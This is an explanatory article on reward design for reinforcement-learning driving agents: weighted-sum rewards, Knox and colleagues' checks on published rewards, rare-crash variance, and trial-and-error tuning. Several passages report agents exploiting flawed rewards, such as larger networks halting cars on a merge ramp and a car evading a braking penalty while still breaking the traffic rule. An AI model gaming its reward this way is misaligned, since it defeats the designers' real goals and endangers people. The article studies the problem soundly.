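# Scalar reward design for driving and other safety-relevant tasks, and the case for splitting the objective

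## What is a scalar reward, and what must a driving reward weigh?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is called scalar because the agent receives a single number after each action, and that number has to reflect everything the designers care about. For a self-driving car, this means putting a late arrival, a jolt, a speeding offence and an injured pedestrian on one scale. Reward design means choosing that scale. Designers face the same problem with video games, robots and language models, but it is easy to see in driving because the goals conflict on ordinary trips and a wrong balance between them can kill someone.

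### Smooth driving against safe driving: the Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. That May, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which included Uber's explanation that emergency braking was disabled while the computer was driving "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

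According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, discarded her tracking history at each change, and recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g. Uber's engineers had defined any such situation as an emergency and programmed the car to delay braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. They added the delay because they feared false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, the car could brake hard only if this would still prevent the collision, not just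 to make it less severe. It was too late to prevent this one, so the car sounded an alert, began slowing gently, and hit her at 39 mph.

Volvo's emergency braking was also off, for an unrelated reason. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brake module had no rule for ranking commands from two systems. In Volvo's simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

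Engineers chose the delay and the braking limit; the car did not learn them from a reward. It is also not certain that comfort was the motive. Business Insider, citing employees and internal emails, reported in 2018 that a product document had set a target of one "bad experience" per ride for a planned demonstration, and that two days later engineers announced they were switching off emergency manoeuvres. The engineers said they did this for safety, because a car that brakes or swerves suddenly can startle inattentive drivers around it. That worry had some basis, since in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that the NTSB counted for Uber's cars in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, another vehicle rear-ended the test car.

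Still, the one-second delay set a tradeoff between needless hard stops and prevented collisions. Uber changed that tradeoff after the crash by removing the delay and allowing hard braking to lessen an impact. A reward function has to set a tradeoff like this for every pair of things it counts.

### Policy, reward, return and value

At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ (its speed and position, the traffic nearby) and picks an action $a$, such as braking or steering left. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule for choosing, usually a neural network that gives a probability to each action. The reward at step $t$ depends on the state, the action and what happens next:

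$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The return is the sum of the rewards over the trip, $G = \sum_t r_t$, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$. Because $J$ is an expectation, a collision that happens on one trip in ten thousand contributes one ten-thousandth of its penalty to $J$.

Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

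$$G_\gamma = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

With ten decisions a second and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision ten seconds away counts for about 37% as much as a collision now. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a close study of published driving rewards, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) treat the undiscounted sum of rewards as the proper measure for a task with a definite end, such as a trip. Nearly all the work they read uses discounting anyway, because it helps deep networks learn.

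The value, or Q-value, of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_\gamma \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,]$$

Values let an agent account for distant consequences when it chooses an action. If braking has a value of −2 and driving on a value of −6, the agent brakes, even though the collision it avoids is still seconds away.

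What remains is to say where $R$ comes from. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and write the weighted sum as

$$r = w_{\text{safety}}\, r_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{progress}}\, r_{\text{progress}} + w_{\text{comfort}}\, r_{\text{comfort}} + w_{\text{rules}}\, r_{\text{rules}}$$

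Most of the reviewed designs add the terms without weights. This is the same as setting every weight to one, which is no more neutral than any other choice, because the result then depends on whether the designer measured speed in metres per second or kilometres per hour.

### Every weight is an exchange rate

In a hypothetical commute, the reward has three terms: −1 for each minute of travel, −3 for each time the car brakes hard and −1,000 for a collision. The agent could learn any of three driving styles.

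| Style | Minutes | Hard brakings | Chance of collision | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Brisk | 16 | 1 | 0 | −16 − 3 = −19 |
| Hurried | 14 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | −14 − 3 − 1 = −18 |

The hurried style scores highest. These weights equate one instance of hard braking with three extra minutes of travel and a collision with 1,000 minutes, or less than 17 hours, so the agent will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing to save anything more than a minute. Few designers would agree to that trade if they saw it stated directly, but it follows from three weights that look reasonable. Raising the collision penalty to 5,000 drops the hurried style to −22, and the brisk one then scores highest. Keeping the collision penalty at 1,000 and doubling the penalty for hard braking to 6 makes the gentle style score highest, but the car becomes safer only because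 the designer penalised hard braking more. Multiplying all three weights by ten would not change the ranking, because only their ratios matter. An agent maximising the sum will give up one unit of component $i$ for anything more than $w_i / w_j$ units of component $j$.

Weighted sums of this kind were still in use in 2026. *CORAL* (2026), a system for city driving, adds terms for mission progress, route following, safety, smoothness and traffic rules, with weights that change over five stages of training. *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026), which trains a driving model that also processes language, weighs trajectory quality, risk avoidance and progress. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the passenger changes the weights by asking for a fast or a comfortable ride. The comfort setting adds 1.5 times the car's speed as a fraction of the limit, and subtracts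 the square of the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. A jerk of about 1.2 in the framework's units therefore cancels the speed reward for a step at the limit. Doubling the jerk quadruples the penalty, so offsetting a further increase in jerk takes more speed as the ride gets rougher.

An emergency stop also produces a large jerk. Under such a reward, the car will brake for a pedestrian only if the collision term outweighs the comfort term at that moment. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues point out the same possible conflict in two earlier designs that penalised hard braking.

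Public bodies openly price injury against money or time, though doing so may seem improper. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation set the value of a statistical life, which is used to price small reductions in the risk of death, at 11.6 million dollars. For this reason, Knox and colleagues suggest that a driving reward might express all its terms in money, which would at least make the exchange rates between them visible.

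### What the reward has to cover, and whose interests count

The attributes that Knox and colleagues list are progress towards the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last includes effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, the government that maintains the road, pollution and the climate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives much the same list.

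The designer must then turn each attribute into a measurement, which is harder than it looks. The simplest collision term is a fixed penalty, under which a scrape at walking pace gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One published alternative multiplies the penalty by the square of the speed plus 0.5. For progress, the obvious measure is the share of the route covered at each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. Knox and colleagues point out that this measure gives an average score of 0.5 both to a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though they would much rather use the second.

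Legal penalties include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison. There is no agreed way to convert between them, and they leave out the harm an offence does to others. Passenger experience is even harder to pin down. A driver who brakes late can frighten a passenger without causing a collision, so counting collisions would miss it. Surveys after each ride would catch some of this, but self-reports are unreliable, so Knox and colleagues wonder whether it would be better to track whether the passenger uses the service again.

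The groups with a stake in these choices want different things. They include passengers, taxi and ride-sharing companies, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and the wider public. A passenger benefits from a smoother ride and a company from more trips per day, while a pedestrian bears part of the risk of both without benefiting. The right weight for each interest may also depend on the vehicle and the region, since driving customs differ. A designer could write a separate reward for each setting, or include the setting in the agent's observations and write one larger reward that depends on it.

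Knox and colleagues name four sources of difficulty, including the number of attributes, the number of stakeholders and the lack of any accepted way to test a reward. They found no research that measures how well a reward function matches its stakeholders' interests. Designers usually train an agent, watch it drive and adjust the reward if they dislike the result. But bad driving can come from a bad reward or from an agent that has not yet learned to maximise a good one, and it is hard to tell which by watching.

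Much of what matters about a trip becomes clear only at its end, and an agent that receives no reward for half an hour has trouble working out which of its thousands of actions were good. So designers add rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good trips, a practice known as reward shaping. For instance, they might penalise lane changes, which gives the agent a reason to stay in its lane even when moving over would give more room to a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues repeat the textbook advice to measure outcomes and leave the means to the agent, but most of the driving rewards they studied do not follow it.

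### What splitting the objective can mean

This raises the questions of why a single reward is so hard to write and whether keeping its components separate helps. In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) give the difficulty of weighing every aspect of driving in one reward as one reason to learn each objective separately. Researchers split objectives at different points, and the resulting designs have little in common beyond the name.

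The smallest change is a vector reward, $\mathbf{r} = [r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_k]$, which keeps the components separate instead of adding them. Li and Czarnecki also allow each component its own discount factor, so that collision avoidance can be evaluated over the next few seconds and progress over the rest of the route. A vector reward alone does not determine what the car should do, because (−1, 5) is neither better nor worse than (0, 2) without a rule for comparing them.

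Separate value functions go further, because the agent learns one value $Q_i(s,a)$ for each component and can forecast collisions and comfort, for example, separately for every available action. The designer can then rank the components or take a weighted sum of their values. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) object that many systems with separate values use a weighted sum, which brings back the fixed exchange rates between components when the agent chooses an action.

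A constraint takes one component out of the reward altogether and limits it:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $c_t$ is a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the amount the designer will tolerate. The designer has to say how many collisions are acceptable instead of choosing a penalty for each one. Regulators and the public can at least argue about the acceptable number.

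Developers can split the objective when they build the reward, by training a separate reward model for each part. A reward model is a network that predicts how people would judge a behaviour. Reward models are best known from language models, where nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Developers can train one on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harm. If they then add the two scores and train the agent on the total, the agent still receives a scalar reward, and somebody still had to choose how to weight the scores.

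## What mistakes do published driving rewards contain?

A designer who adds several reward components into one number can test the result before training an agent by calculating the total reward for particular trips. Knox and colleagues did this for published driving rewards in a study that first appeared in 2021, with a revised version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They gathered every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues and added some from venues devoted to driving, for a total of 19. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study and asked their authors for details missing from the papers. Because this method doesn't involve training an agent, there is no risk of mistaking poor training for a bad reward.

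The study sets out eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a definite flaw, while failing any of the other four is a reason to re-examine it.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Reward for a manner of driving instead of an outcome | Shaping in 13 of 19 papers |
| 2. Wrong ordering | A worse trip scoring above a better one | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
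| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | Driving with an unacceptable crash rate scoring above not driving | 9 of 9 testable rewards |
| 4. Loophole | Bad behaviour that earns extra reward | No blatant case |
| 5. Missing attribute | An outcome that matters but earns and costs nothing | Not counted |
| 6. Redundant attribute | One outcome counted in two terms | Not counted |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | A reward adjusted until the agent behaved | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
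| 8. Incomplete description | Missing time limits, discount factors and similar details | 9 of 10 papers |

### Paying for the manner of driving

In the 13 papers with reward shaping, agents earned extra reward for overtaking or for keeping away from other vehicles, and lost reward for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. Two more papers were borderline, including one that rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane. That is the law in some US states and only a habit elsewhere, so whether it counts as shaping depends on where the car is.

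An agent will keep to these habits even when they make its driving worse. One of the 13 papers reports that its agent, trained on a racing game, did not take the best line through bends because the reward encouraged it to stay in the middle of the track.

Knox and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary tradeoff. If a reward weights fuel and collisions correctly, an agent that does slightly worse on one to do better on the other is making a trade the designer wanted. Steering straight has no value in itself, so whatever the agent gives up for it is lost. The loss is easy to miss because shaping often speeds up learning at first, even when it lowers the best performance the agent can reach.

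Designers can shape a reward without this risk. The best-known method gives every state a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

$$F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a trip, the intermediate terms cancel and these shaping rewards sum to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If every final state has a potential of zero, this total is the same whatever the agent does, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best. With discounting, $\Phi(s_{t+1})$ in each shaping reward becomes $\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$. To keep the car near the lane centre, a designer could set the potential to minus the distance from the centre. The car then loses reward as it moves away and regains the same amount as it returns, so steering around a pedestrian leaves its total shaping reward unchanged. Under the usual penalty, it would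 lose reward for every moment off centre.

Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind, and only two acknowledged that they were shaping. Five did not report the return their agents achieved, so readers could not tell whether frequent collisions came from incomplete training or from the reward.

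### When a crash scores higher than staying parked

People find it hard to put a number on a trip but easy to say which of two trips is better, at least when the difference is large. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could test only nine of the ten rewards this way, because the tenth was for a highway task in which collisions apparently could not happen. The car that crashed scored higher under seven of the nine.

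Some published rewards deduct far too little for collisions to outweigh the points for driving. The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers still use, gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecks the car. Knox and colleagues estimate that crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip earns 501 points, while staying parked earns 0. CIRL, a driving agent from 2018, loses 100 points for hitting a vehicle but earns 60 points for every tenth of a second at 60 km/h, so it regains the lost points in less than 0.2 seconds at that speed.

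These estimates leave out discounting, which most of the papers used in training. Including it would not make a reward like CARLA's or CIRL's look better. The progress comes before the crash, so discounting shrinks the crash penalty more than the reward for progress.

### How many crashes will a reward accept?

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, as they should. To test these further, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before the reward rated driving no better than staying parked. Let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked score the same when

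$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

which gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for each crash, and covers another half trip on the way to the crash itself:

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length in km}$$

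On a hypothetical 10 km trip, success earns 100 points, spread evenly along the route, and staying parked earns 0. A crash deducts 100 points, so crashing halfway leaves the car with 50 − 100 = −50. Driving and parking then have the same expected score when the probability of success is $p = 50/150 = 1/3$, or one successful trip for every two crashes. At that rate the car drives (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km per crash, so any car that averages more than 10 km between crashes scores better than a parked one.

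With a crash penalty of $C$ points instead of 100, the same calculation gives $C/10$ km per crash. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would need a penalty of 10 million points, which is what the car would earn by driving that far at 10 points per kilometre. A penalty can therefore be much larger than the reward for one trip and still be far too small.

One of the two rewards that passed the ordering check comes from a 2018 study of turning at intersections. It gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimated a return of 0.8 for a successful turn of about 20 metres, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for waiting until the 20-second limit. These returns give $p = 9.1/10.9 \approx 0.83$, or about one crash every 110 metres. The other reward, whose collision penalty grows with the square of the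 speed, gives about one crash per kilometre.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk teenager would crash. They took the rate of police-reported crashes among US drivers aged 16 and 17, the highest of any age group, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much drunkenness raises the risk. This gives roughly one crash every 75,000 km when sober and every 2,000 km when drunk. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. In the hypothetical trip above, the crash penalty would have to be about 20,000 points to require a car to drive even as safely as the drunk teenager.

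The comparison is rough, but not nearly rough enough to explain a factor of 2,000. Police reports miss minor crashes, and a simulated task consisting of a single intersection is more dangerous per metre than ordinary driving. One of the nine rewards was also for the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world standards.

The calculation shows which drivers would score above a parked car, but the best available policy may be much safer, so an agent trained on such a reward will not necessarily crash every kilometre. Even a small penalty is enough when avoiding a collision barely reduces the rest of the reward. The fast-driving agent in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* earns 3 points a second for driving at the speed limit and loses 50 for a collision, so 17 seconds at the limit make up for a crash. It also loses 10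 points a second for stopping without a reason. Yet it had no collisions in 25 test runs on a simulated road with one lane in each direction. The size of the penalty matters most when driving safely takes more time, as when a car waits for a larger gap in traffic or slows down beside a parked van that might hide a child.

### Large penalties and the car that never moves

Knox and colleagues concede that correcting the reward with a much larger crash penalty can backfire. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so if the penalty is large enough, it learns that staying still earns more reward than driving at its current skill. It then stops driving and never gathers the experience it would need to improve.

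Extreme versions of this problem are easy to find. One of the comparison methods in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) gives −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, so a car can get the highest possible score by staying parked. Outside driving, *RLVP* (2026) tested training an agent on a penalty alone, and the agent's success rate fell to zero in every run. Neither design rewards completing the task, but the problem that Knox and colleagues describe can arise even when arrival earns a reward.

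Knox and colleagues propose separating the description of the task from the means of learning it. The largest penalty an agent can learn from rises as its driving improves, but the acceptable risk of a crash does not depend on the driver's skill. The designer should therefore fix the true penalty at a level that people would accept, begin training with a small fraction of it, and raise it to the full amount, so that by the end the agent is maximising the true reward. Starting from a policy that already drives tolerably would also help. They did not test either idea and leave a demonstration to future work.

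Other designers discourage standing still. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator and lists 11 that end the episode when the car stays still for too long, commonly 30 to 60 seconds. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning driving policies, penalises a car for driving slower than 2 metres per second when it should be moving and the way ahead is clear.

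Such rules matter because they change the return from parking, and therefore how much crash risk is acceptable under the reward. In the intersection study, the car had 60 seconds instead of 20 in scenarios where something blocked its view, so it lost 3 points instead of 1 if it waited to the end. If the other returns stay the same, the acceptable distance between crashes falls from about 110 metres to 47, even though the reward function has not changed. This is the reason for the eighth check. Only one of the ten closely studied papers thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

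### Components that are hard to define

A designer can also make mistakes before choosing any weights. To avoid rewarding a taxi that always stops halfway, Knox and colleagues considered measuring progress by how useful each drop-off point would be to the passenger. They suspected the worst point would be far from both the start and the destination. But usefulness also depends on the errand, since a passenger going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or only want a snack. The car will rarely have this information, although passengers could choose to report when a trip is important.

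For traffic law, the designer would need to list the laws and penalties in every region where the car drives and put the penalties on one scale. Adding the costs that an offence imposes on police, courts and other road users may count some of them twice, because a separate collision term may already include them. The sixth check is for this kind of overlap. For example, a collision penalty and a repair charge both cover damage to the car, but the designer cannot just delete one, because only the collision penalty covers injuries and only the repair charge covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the car, then dropping the repairs part because the repair charge already covers it.

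The opposite problem is leaving out something that matters, such as passenger experience. If the reward has no term for it, the agent isn't penalized for frightening its passengers, and if the reward also includes progress, the agent has an incentive to accelerate and brake hard. In the fifth check, the designer looks for such omissions.

### Loopholes, and an experiment with merging traffic

Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers' rewards. The worst case was the race car that kept to the middle of the track. They did not take the lack of blatant loopholes as a sign of good design, because most of the designers had probably adjusted their rewards by trial and error and would have noticed a car driving in circles to collect progress points.

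The passenger-directed framework first penalised the car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or pedestrian crossing. The car stopped too early when that distance was long, and when it was shortened, the car learned to avoid the penalty while still breaking the traffic rule. The designers then replaced the distance rule with an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line, so that the car stopped as it would behind real traffic.

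Catching loopholes this way works only if the agent finds them while the designer is still watching. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when the agent becomes more capable. They simulated a motorway where cars join from a ramp. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving, speeding up when they could and slowing when too close to the car in front. A learned policy controlled the acceleration of the rest. The true goal was short journeys with little acceleration, but the training reward replaced journey time with average speed, which seems almost equivalent. The researchers trained neural networks of very different sizes on this reward and scored each on the true goal.

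Small networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the traffic on the main road. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Stopping can score higher because the reward is average speed. Suppose, hypothetically, that merging slows 20 cars from 30 to 27 metres per second. The average is then 27, but if one car stays on the ramp and the other 19 keep going at 30, it is 28.5. The stopped car's passengers never arrive, so the average journey time rises sharply. The switch from merging to stopping came suddenly at a certain network size and was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

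Pan and colleagues built nine such flawed rewards, four for traffic and the others for a pandemic simulation, a video game and insulin dosing. Five led to worse results on the true goal, and in four of these the drop was sudden. In traffic, penalising lane changes too little and measuring speed only near the merge both caused harm, but penalising acceleration too little did not. The researchers planted these flaws deliberately, so the count doesn't measure how common loopholes are in practice. But the results make the clean record of the driving papers less reassuring, because a reward adjusted until a small network behaves may still contain a loophole that a larger one will find. Knox and colleagues raised a similar concern about training time, suspecting that designers train for longer after settling on a reward than while adjusting it.

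In the merging task, the flawed reward and the true goal moved in opposite directions, but this was the exception among the cases that Pan and colleagues tested. In the others, agents exploited the flawed reward even though it was strongly correlated with the true goal, so checking that the two usually rise together would not have been enough.

### Has practice changed?

Shaping is still common. Delavari and colleagues found that the most frequent reward terms in the CARLA papers were collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre, and that heading and steering terms were also widely used. They class the lane-centre and heading terms as safety measures, although neither measures harm. In a 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that many reward terms were badly formulated and that the field had no standard versions of them. Knox and colleagues had published their checks three years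 earlier, but the review still called for a framework for validating rewards.

Recent rewards can still fail those checks badly. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point per unit of distance and deducts points for leaving the lane centre and 40 for a crash. If the unit is a metre, a car that crashes halfway through a trip longer than about 80 metres scores higher than one that stays parked. The paper's best agent completed 49% of its trips and averaged 217 points, while a version that completed only 17% still averaged 176. A car standing in the middle of its lane would score about 0, so whatever the unit, a driver that fails five trips out of six scores far higher than one that stays put.

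The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gain 1 point for reaching their goal and lose 0.75 for a collision. They earn nothing for partial progress, so a car that crashes and never arrives scores below a parked one, as it should. But three successful trips are enough to offset four crashes. The simulation also continues after a collision, so a car can hit another vehicle once, drive on to its goal and finish with 0.25 points, more than if it had stayed parked.

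*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a larger penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist (15 points) than for hitting a vehicle (10 points), and a reward of 25 points for arriving. But it also deducts 15 points for leaving the road, so these penalties give the car no reason to drive onto an empty verge to avoid a pedestrian.

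Other designers have made collision terms more realistic by scaling the penalty with the speed of impact. Part of the reward in CRAFT does this, as does the reward in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026), where hitting a vehicle at 10 metres per second is penalised twice as much as touching it at almost no speed. Sisask and colleagues want simulated traffic with many kinds of driver, so they draw each agent's basic penalties for collisions and for running red lights at random between 0 and 1. As a result, some agents lose more for running a red light than for a crash.

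A newer type of reward multiplies components instead of adding them. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress along the route by factors for speed, comfort, lane position and other qualities. Most of these factors lie between 0.1 and 1, so bad driving reduces the reward for progress but never to zero. A collision replaces the score for the whole 3.2-second stretch with −5, so points from earlier in that stretch can't offset the crash. This removes the fault that Knox and colleagues found in seven of nine rewards, at least within those few seconds. The penalty is −5 at any speed, whether the car hits a pedestrian or a parked car. *CaRL* (2025) also multiplies progress by quality factors, and deducts as much for running a red light as for a collision.

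## Why is it hard to find the right weights?

Many published driving rewards penalise collisions far too little. Because a competent driver hardly ever crashes, the penalty has to be enormous to affect the average return, and an agent learns very slowly from a penalty that is so large and so rare.

### Rare accidents need huge penalties

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, worked this out for a car learning to overtake. A trip without an accident earns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the car overtakes, and a trip with an accident earns $-r$. Accidents with probability $p$ lower the expected return by $pr$. When $r$ is much smaller than $1/p$, this is negligible, and the agent may earn more by overtaking recklessly than by sometimes staying in its lane. To keep the probability of an accident down to $p$,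 the designer therefore needs a penalty far above $1/p$, as in the earlier comparison between driving and staying parked.

The trouble is what such a penalty does to the variance of the return, which measures how widely returns scatter from trip to trip:

$$\mathrm{Var}[G] \approx p\,r^2$$

Suppose a car earns at most 1 point on an ordinary trip, has an accident on 1 trip in 100,000, and loses 100,000 points for each accident. Accidents then lower the expected return by 1 point, so this is about the smallest penalty that makes a difference. The variance of the return is 0.00001 × 100,000² = 100,000. The average return over $n$ trips typically differs from the true mean by $\sqrt{100{,}000/n}$, so estimating the mean to within 0.1 takes about 10 million trips. Only about 100 of those trips include an accident, and nearly all the uncertainty in the estimate comes from random variation in that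 number.

Training is harder still, because the agent needs a new estimate whenever its policy changes. In policy-gradient learning, a common method, the agent drives a batch of trips and then makes the actions from high-return trips more likely. A batch of 1,000 trips has about a 1% chance of including an accident. In about 99 updates out of 100, the agent learns only to overtake more quickly and smoothly, and when an accident occurs, its penalty outweighs all the other rewards in the batch. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an accident probability of about one in a billion. At that probability, with a penalty of a billion points, estimating the mean return to within 0.1 would take 100 billion trips.

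Dividing every reward by 100,000 doesn't help, since only the ratios between rewards matter. Subtracting a baseline, the standard remedy for noisy returns, doesn't help either. The baseline is roughly the return the agent would expect anyway, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that estimating it runs into the same high variance. They add that if an accident has probability $p$ per trip, an agent needs about $1/p$ trips on average to see one, which sets a minimum number of trips for any algorithm that learns from the expected return.

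That minimum assumes that accidents happen at their natural rate, but a simulator can make them more frequent. If it stages enough dangerous situations to cause an accident on 1 trip in 100, the designer can divide each penalty by 1,000 to correct for the excess. The accident term still averages 1 point per trip, but its variance falls to about 0.01 × 100² = 100, so 10,000 trips give the same precision as 10 million at the natural rate. This works only if the designer knows how often the staged situations occur on real roads and has staged the ones that matter. The designer can also penalize near-misses, which are more frequent than crashes, but this is a form of reward shaping and can distort the policy in the ways already described.

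A learned critic can also help. This second network estimates the value of each action, so the agent can get a poor score whenever it follows another car too closely, even if it doesn't crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that replacing the return with an accurate value estimate leaves the average learning signal unchanged. But if the training data contains almost no accidents, the critic's estimates for dangerous situations will be poor. The researchers used a baseline instead in their own experiments, because values are harder to estimate when other drivers' behaviour depends on more than the current scene.

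They had more success reducing another source of variance, the number of decisions in a trip. Their test, a busy merge in which cars from both sides need to cross over, took about 250 decisions at ten per second. They cut this to 20 or 30 by separating choices, such as whether to change lane, from the short manoeuvres that carry them out. To prevent accidents, they stopped relying on a penalty and enforced safety with fixed constraints outside the learned part.

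### Tuning by trial and error

Trial-and-error tuning also works poorly when accidents are rare. All eight author teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues had used it. Suppose a designer runs 1,000 test trips after each change to the weights. A policy that crashes once in 100,000 trips has a 99% chance of finishing the test without a crash, and one that crashes ten times as often still has a 90% chance. The designer can see whether the ride is jerky or slow but learns almost nothing about whether the collision weight is right.

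Knox and colleagues also object in principle to designing rewards by trial and error. The reward is supposed to define the task, and designers who keep changing it until their algorithm succeeds are fitting the task to the algorithm. They accept trial and error for shaping terms, which are only a training aid, and when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested what this kind of tuning leads to. Of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Their experiments used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be fed for as many of them as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance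 of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 such rewards, training ten agents on each under several settings of Q-learning, a standard algorithm. They then ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. The rankings barely agreed between settings, so a reward that was good under one setting was not reliably good under another. The correlations were only 0.04 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. One reward gave −1 in every situation except being both fed and not thirsty, which earned 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents trained on it spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of their 400,000 training steps fed. With a discount factor of 0.99, they spent only 5,000 to 20,000 steps fed.

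Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a reward, so some of this disagreement may not come from learning difficulties. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience changes the agent's estimates, does not change the best policy, yet the correlation was still only 0.11. Comparing four algorithms on 107 rewards gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

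Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, to spend an hour choosing a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. More than half (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. 83% of the rewards were correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were correct when the two were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 points for each step spent hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the best policy under that reward was to stay by the water and go hungry.

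Most participants (83%) had given each situation a number to match how good they thought it was, without working out what those numbers would add up to over 200 steps. Designers can make the same mistake with a driving reward that includes a small bonus at every time step. Making the bonus smaller may not be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a constructed example in which even a slight reward for reaching an intermediate goal makes it optimal to stay there forever.

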